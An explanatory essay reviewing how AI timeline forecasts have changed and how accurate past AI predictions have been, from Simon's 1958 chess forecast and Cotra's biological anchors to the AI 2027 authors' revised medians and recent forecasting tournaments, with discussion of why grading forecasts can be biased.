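Many readers took 2027 for the authors' best estimate of when human-level AI would arrive. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the authors, explains that the scenario's dates were close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. By publication his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. They later moved further out:

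| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | – | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

These dates come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), which inferred some of the older ones from probabilities for other years. Lifland moved his date from 2060 to 2050 after badly underestimating progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. In 2025 he moved it later after correcting errors in the group's model and reading METR's experiment, and later again after seeing the first results from a new model. Kokotajlo thought progress was somewhat slower than in the AI 2027 scenario. By August 2026 the group's dates were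 slightly earlier again.

The group also changed what it extrapolates. Its earlier method relied on the time horizon at which AI could replace programmers, but nobody knows what that horizon is, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The group now gives more weight to how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo puts the current speed-up at 2 times and the target at 20. He estimates that the gain above 1 doubles every five months, so growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The target is clearer than before, but the current speed-up is much harder to measure than a time horizon.

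The 2025 model gave a median of December 2028 for an AI that could outperform the best programmers. Lifland chose 2030 instead because he suspected the model was missing something, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

### One wrong rate in a long-run model

Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model used comparisons with the human brain to estimate when developers could afford enough computing power to train AI that matches people. The date can't be scored yet, but several of the trends behind it can. In a retrospective that a reader quotes in the discussion of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Scott Alexander finds that Cotra was close on spending and on how much computing a dollar buys. She assumed algorithmic efficiency would grow 30% a year, but it grew about 200%, roughly tripling each year.

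That mistake alone can add years to a forecast. If training compute grows fourfold a year, effective compute grows 5.2-fold a year with Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress and 12-fold with the actual rate. A target that requires a million times more effective compute is then 8.4 years away at Cotra's rate and 5.6 years away at the actual one.

Cotra's estimate relied mainly on a study of how much the computing needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, had fallen. Alexander argues that researchers had already found most of the easy improvements on that task, while many more remained at the frontier. Cotra had said she was least sure about this input. Forecasters who check only whether a model's trends are precise can miss this kind of error, because the AlexNet trend was real but described the wrong task.

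### Predictions about work and driving

In 1958, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965, Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within 20 years. More than 40 years after that deadline, they still can't. Early programs had proved theorems and solved puzzles with clear rules, and Simon expected them to succeed at work without clear rules too. He gave no measured trend, so we can't tell how much of his error came from misjudging the rate of progress and how much from misjudging what the target required.

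Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped start the deep-learning boom, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Besides reading images, radiologists decide which scans a patient needs and discuss the results with other doctors, so even software that read every image perfectly would not do their whole job. Hospitals also need time to test and buy such software. The forecast therefore missed both a bottleneck and a lag, and the number of radiologists still working doesn't show how much each contributed to the error.

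Self-driving cars improved quickly at first. In 2004, no vehicle finished a desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the best one covered about seven miles. Five vehicles finished the following year. But Waymo didn't offer the general public rides without a driver until 2020, in part of the Phoenix area. According to a comment on *The case for AGI by 2030*, Elon Musk predicted full autonomy within about a year nearly every year from 2015 to 2025.

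Most of the remaining work on self-driving cars concerned rare situations. Suppose a car handles 99.9% of miles without help, up from 90%. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would still have to intervene ten times a year. To need help only once every ten years, the car has to handle 99.999% of miles. That requires another 100-fold reduction in failures, as large as the one from 90% to 99.9%. A forecaster who watched the percentage would have thought the job was nearly done when, measured in factors of ten, it was only half done.

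Some more recent forecasts also expected progress too soon. *2025 in AI predictions* lists several, including one person's estimate of a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 2025. Another forecaster was willing to bet $100,000 on human-level AI by the end of that year. Neither happened, and both predictions were about what AI could do, so forecasters have overestimated AI's capabilities as well as its effects on society.

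In 2021, Kokotajlo made unusually detailed predictions about the next five years. His co-author Scott Alexander judges most of them correct in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. But Kokotajlo underestimated AI's skill at the negotiation game Diplomacy, at which it beat people in 2022, three years earlier than he expected. He also overestimated one of AI's effects on society, predicting a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not appear.

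| Made, and due | What was forecast | Outcome | Error | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958, for 1968 | A computer is world chess champion | 1997 | 29 years early | Rate too high |
| 1965, for 1985 | Machines can do any human work | Not by 2026 | At least 41 years early | No trend given |
| 2016, for 2021 to 2026 | AI makes training radiologists pointless | Hospitals still train them | Not yet known | Bottleneck and missed lag |
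| 2015 to 2025, usually a year ahead | Tesla cars drive themselves | Musk kept repeating the forecast | Up to about ten years early | Slow progress on rare cases |
| 2021, for 2025 | AI beats people at Diplomacy | 2022 | 3 years late | Rate too low |
| Start of 2025, for end of 2025 | Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI: $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.9 times too low | Outdated level and rate too low |
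| Start of 2025, for end of 2025 | 2% of Americans name technology as the top US problem | About 0.6% | 3 times too high | Rate too high |

### Dates that moved but have no score

The AI Impacts survey of researchers and Metaculus both give much earlier dates for human-level AI than they used to, but the new dates could prove less accurate than the old ones. Sarma and colleagues call the lack of resolved forecasts a major weakness of the field, because without them nobody can tell how well the forecasting methods work.

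If forecasters use all the evidence they have, new evidence should be about as likely to push their dates later as earlier. Years of movement in one direction suggest that they reacted too slowly, or that one large surprise affected them all. Recent forecasts have moved in both directions. Kokotajlo's median date moved 43 years earlier between 2018 and 2022, and then moved back by almost four years.

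In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt was sceptical and tried to make the forecast specific enough for people to judge whether it came true. The deadline is close, but people will probably still disagree about whether a system that proves new theorems but can't run a laboratory matches a Nobel Prize winner.

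### Do forecasters underestimate benchmarks and overestimate effects?

The record up to 2022 fits this pattern fairly well. Forecasters greatly underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and the olympiad, while Simon, Hinton and Musk expected machines to take over human work much too soon. The pattern may also extend beyond AI. Experts in FRI's tournament expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, about twice what they had predicted. Building physical equipment and lowering its cost may take longer than most people expect.

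The survey for 2025 fits less well. Its benchmark forecasts were mostly close, with errors in both directions. Among the real-world effects, revenue was the biggest surprise. Respondents expected $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a combined figure of $4.7 billion, based partly on data from August 2024, but the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. If respondents multiplied the outdated figure by the growth they expected, that figure accounts for about half of the error on a logarithmic scale, and the rest is because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, faster than they had assumed.

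The forecasters also underestimated the danger that AI would help create biological and chemical weapons. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for this risk from medium to high, and it did. This rating describes what a model could help someone do, so it falls between a benchmark result and a real-world effect. They overestimated public concern about technology. To match their forecast, concern would have had to change among people who may not use AI at all.

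Forecasting errors therefore don't divide simply between benchmarks and real-world effects. Revenue can rise quickly when customers spend more on something that already works for them. Replacing radiologists or filling the roads with driverless cars can be delayed by rare failures, other parts of the job and decisions by people with little reason to hurry. The more an outcome depends on such things, the more likely forecasters seem to expect it too soon, although this explanation fits the known cases partly because it was devised after seeing them.

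Metaculus questions allow a more systematic check of past forecasts. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) covers 69 resolved questions out of 111 that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. Open Philanthropy (2023) found a significant difference in bias between questions about benchmarks and those about research publications and computing power. The difference between benchmark and economic questions was less certain. An earlier check of 64 resolved Metaculus questions had found only weak, inconclusive evidence of a bias towards expecting fast progress. Mixing different kinds of questions may have masked biases in different directions.

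### Could the pattern be an illusion?

People remember Simon and Hinton because they were famous and wrong. Nobody kept a list of every prediction made about AI in 1965 or 2016, so these cases can't show how often experts overestimated its effects. Most of the evidence that forecasters underestimate progress on benchmarks comes from tournaments, which avoid this problem by fixing their questions in advance. That evidence is therefore much better than the evidence that experts overestimate AI's effects.

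Forecasting questions can be unrepresentative. Researchers prefer benchmarks on which models have begun to make progress, because a benchmark that every model fails can't rank them. If the people who set forecasting questions choose benchmarks that are about to become easy, forecasters who rely on the average past rate will be too pessimistic. This can't explain all of the forecasting errors, because MATH seemed so hard in 2021 that at least one person told its creators it was pointless, and the olympiad's organisers write new problems each year for teenagers.

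Percentage scores also exaggerate surprises in one direction. Forecasters were predicting the best score by any model, which can only rise. When the best MATH score was 6.9%, a forecast of 12.7% could therefore be at most about 6 points too high, but it could be 87 points too low. Comparing outcomes with the forecasters' full probability ranges deals with this problem, and the forecasts of 2022 MATH and MMLU scores still look seriously wrong.

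Timing creates a larger bias. A forecast for the end of 2026 is known to be too low as soon as a model beats it, but nobody can call it too high until the year is over. Suppose forecasters make 100 unbiased predictions, 50 too low and 50 too high. If models have passed 20 of them by the middle of the year, a reviewer then would find 20 underestimates and no overestimates. The panel's time-horizon forecast, its LiveCodeBench Pro forecast and Cotra's forecast for 2026 all look too cautious partly because people noticed the errors before the deadline.

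Long-run forecasts have the opposite problem, because those that came due decades ago were made when computers were much weaker and there was almost no data on trends. When FRI published the results of its tournament, only 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the next group resolves in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

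So far, forecasters' short-run accuracy has been a poor guide to which long-run forecasts to believe. In FRI's tournament, participants' accuracy on resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risks. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores but disagree by decades about when AI will be able to do most work, because they disagree about how much the benchmarks leave out.
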